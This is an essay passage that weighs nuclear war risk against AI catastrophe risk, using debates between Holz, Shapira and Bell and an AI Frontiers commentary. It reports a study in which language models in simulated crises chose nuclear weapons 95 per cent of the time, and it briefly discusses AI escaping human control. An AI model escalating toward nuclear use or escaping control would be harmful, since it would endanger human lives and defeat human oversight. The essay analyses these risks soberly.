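Holz gave a stronger reason for putting nuclear war first than the one about flight times. He told Shapira that it "can happen in the next hour". Thousands of weapons already exist, and a few individuals can each order a launch with no one to check them, whereas an AI system that could defeat every human effort to stop it would still have to be invented.

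Shapira, who thinks rogue AI is the most urgent danger, replied in effect that readiness has not led to disaster. He said there is a good chance every year that nobody starts a nuclear war, and that "muddle through is a proven strategy for nuclear risk". Holz asked why the same would not be true of AI.

Surviving so far is weaker evidence than it sounds. Shapira himself put the chance that nuclear war kills at least half of humanity by 2050 at about 20 per cent. Spread evenly over the 24 years from 2026, that comes to a little under one per cent a year:

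1 − (1 − 0.0093)²⁴ ≈ 0.20

At that rate, any single year has a 99 per cent chance of passing safely. People could get through decades without a sound plan, believe they had found one, and still be running an enormous risk.

Shapira's figure for nuclear war is close to Holz's estimate of 10 or perhaps 20 per cent for uncontrollable AI. Holz thought the chance of civilisation ending from any cause over roughly a century was most likely 30 or 40 per cent, perhaps up to 50, and would be "shocked" if the true figure were below 20. These are two people's judgements about differently defined events, so the exact differences between the figures aren't meaningful. But the estimates don't support the view that either nuclear weapons or AI poses a much larger risk than the other.

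If the probabilities are close, the ranking of the two risks depends largely on how much worse extinction is than collapse. Holz's definition of doom allows for survivors in a world without electricity or functioning governments. Shapira fears an AI system that kills everyone, leaving nobody to rebuild. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse could accept everything Bell says about missiles and still rank AI first.

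### When AI makes nuclear war more likely

Much of the argument in 2026 was about AI as a cause of nuclear war, which makes the two risks harder to compare. The commentary in AI Frontiers rejects the familiar story in which a machine launches the missiles. In a King's College London study, language models in simulated international crises chose nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. But governments have strong reasons not to give a model that choice. An enemy could manipulate its inputs, it has no past war between nuclear-armed opponents to learn from, and political leaders do not like to give up their most important decision. One review of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

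The article's real worry is that AI will lead people to start the war. It describes three ways this could happen:

- **Arms racing.** China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, or 16 per cent as many. Leaders who see AI as winner-takes-all would not feel safe with 16 per cent of a rival's capability.
- **Miscalculation.** Deepfakes and faulty analysis can mislead governments, and it is hard to count an opponent's AI capabilities as one counts ships or warheads.
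- **Speed.** Some new hypersonic missiles use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences. They could cut the time for a decision from between 15 and 30 minutes to single digits.

The third is directly relevant to Bell's argument. She ranks nuclear weapons first partly because a nuclear war could unfold in about half an hour. AI would worsen the danger she describes if it gave leaders less time to recognise a false alarm.

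The article is too confident in treating a leader who consults an AI about a nuclear strike as nearly as implausible as one who lets it decide. AI could affect the decision even if the president never consults a chatbot. Officers or analysts might use it to sort warning data several steps earlier, and the president would see only their conclusion. Slovic and Lin worry more that current AI could impair leaders' own judgement, even without superintelligence or evil intent. The AI Frontiers piece also says that fear of AI in nuclear decisions drove the Clock to 85 seconds, which goes well beyond the board's explanation.

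Some writers think that talk of AI extinction distracts from dangers like these. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, complained that the tech world was too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real scare between nuclear powers. By contrast, the declaration that more than a dozen Nobel laureates signed in Rome in July 2026 urged leaders to halt the arms races in AI and nuclear weapons, and asked the public to mobilise before people lost control entirely, as Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin reported.

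These arguments, made by others, show why Bell's ranking is hard to test when the dangers overlap, as she says they do. Holz suggested to Shapira that one compare a world with climate change to one without it and see how much the other risks rise, a test that also works for AI.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of nuclear war over some period is 6 per cent without AI and 10 per cent with it. Suppose also that there is a 7 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe that involves no nuclear weapons, and ignore the small chance that both happen. There are two reasonable ways to compare the dangers:

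| Danger | Chance that it destroys civilisation directly | Risk that would disappear without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 10% | 10% |
| AI | 7% | 11% |

Nuclear weapons rank first in the middle column and AI ranks first in the last, though both columns use the same facts. The order changes because of the four points of nuclear risk that AI adds. Removing either nuclear weapons or AI would eliminate those points, so they can be counted under either danger. Bell's ranking fits the middle column best, since she is asking which danger would do the most damage fastest. The last column, together with some idea of how much of each risk people can remove, is more useful for deciding where to direct effort.

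### What Bell wants people to do

Bell's proposals are mostly about nuclear weapons. She told Ploughshares that it was hard to name one priority, because fixing one part of the problem leaves the rest. For example, talks with Russia would not deal with China's growing arsenal. She also mentioned a treaty to ban the production of material for nuclear weapons, and asked whether governments were still committed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty after thirty years of "stasis". She did not propose a rule for AI in either 2025 interview.

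Bell advises the public to learn how the existing controls work, understand what is at stake and "demand action from leaders at all levels". She said that politicians will not act unless they hear from voters, and that they have not had to answer questions about nuclear weapons. She does not want people to build fallout shelters. In the Portside repost she says the debate about existential risk has become too exclusive, and that people in her hometown of Tuxedo, which has no stoplights, should be as much a part of it as people in Washington.

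Bell would interest people in nuclear risk by starting from what already worries them. She gave Ploughshares the examples of climate change, pandemics and AI, and said people need to realise that these "are interconnected with the nuclear threat". Using AI to start a conversation about nuclear weapons is sensible for someone who thinks the public has forgotten them, but it can leave out the dangers of AI that have nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

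Her remedies, fewer weapons and regular talks between rivals, would make a false alarm less likely to lead to war, whether a person or an AI system made the mistake. But they have the same limit, because they would do little about an AI system that escaped human control and caused harm without nuclear weapons.
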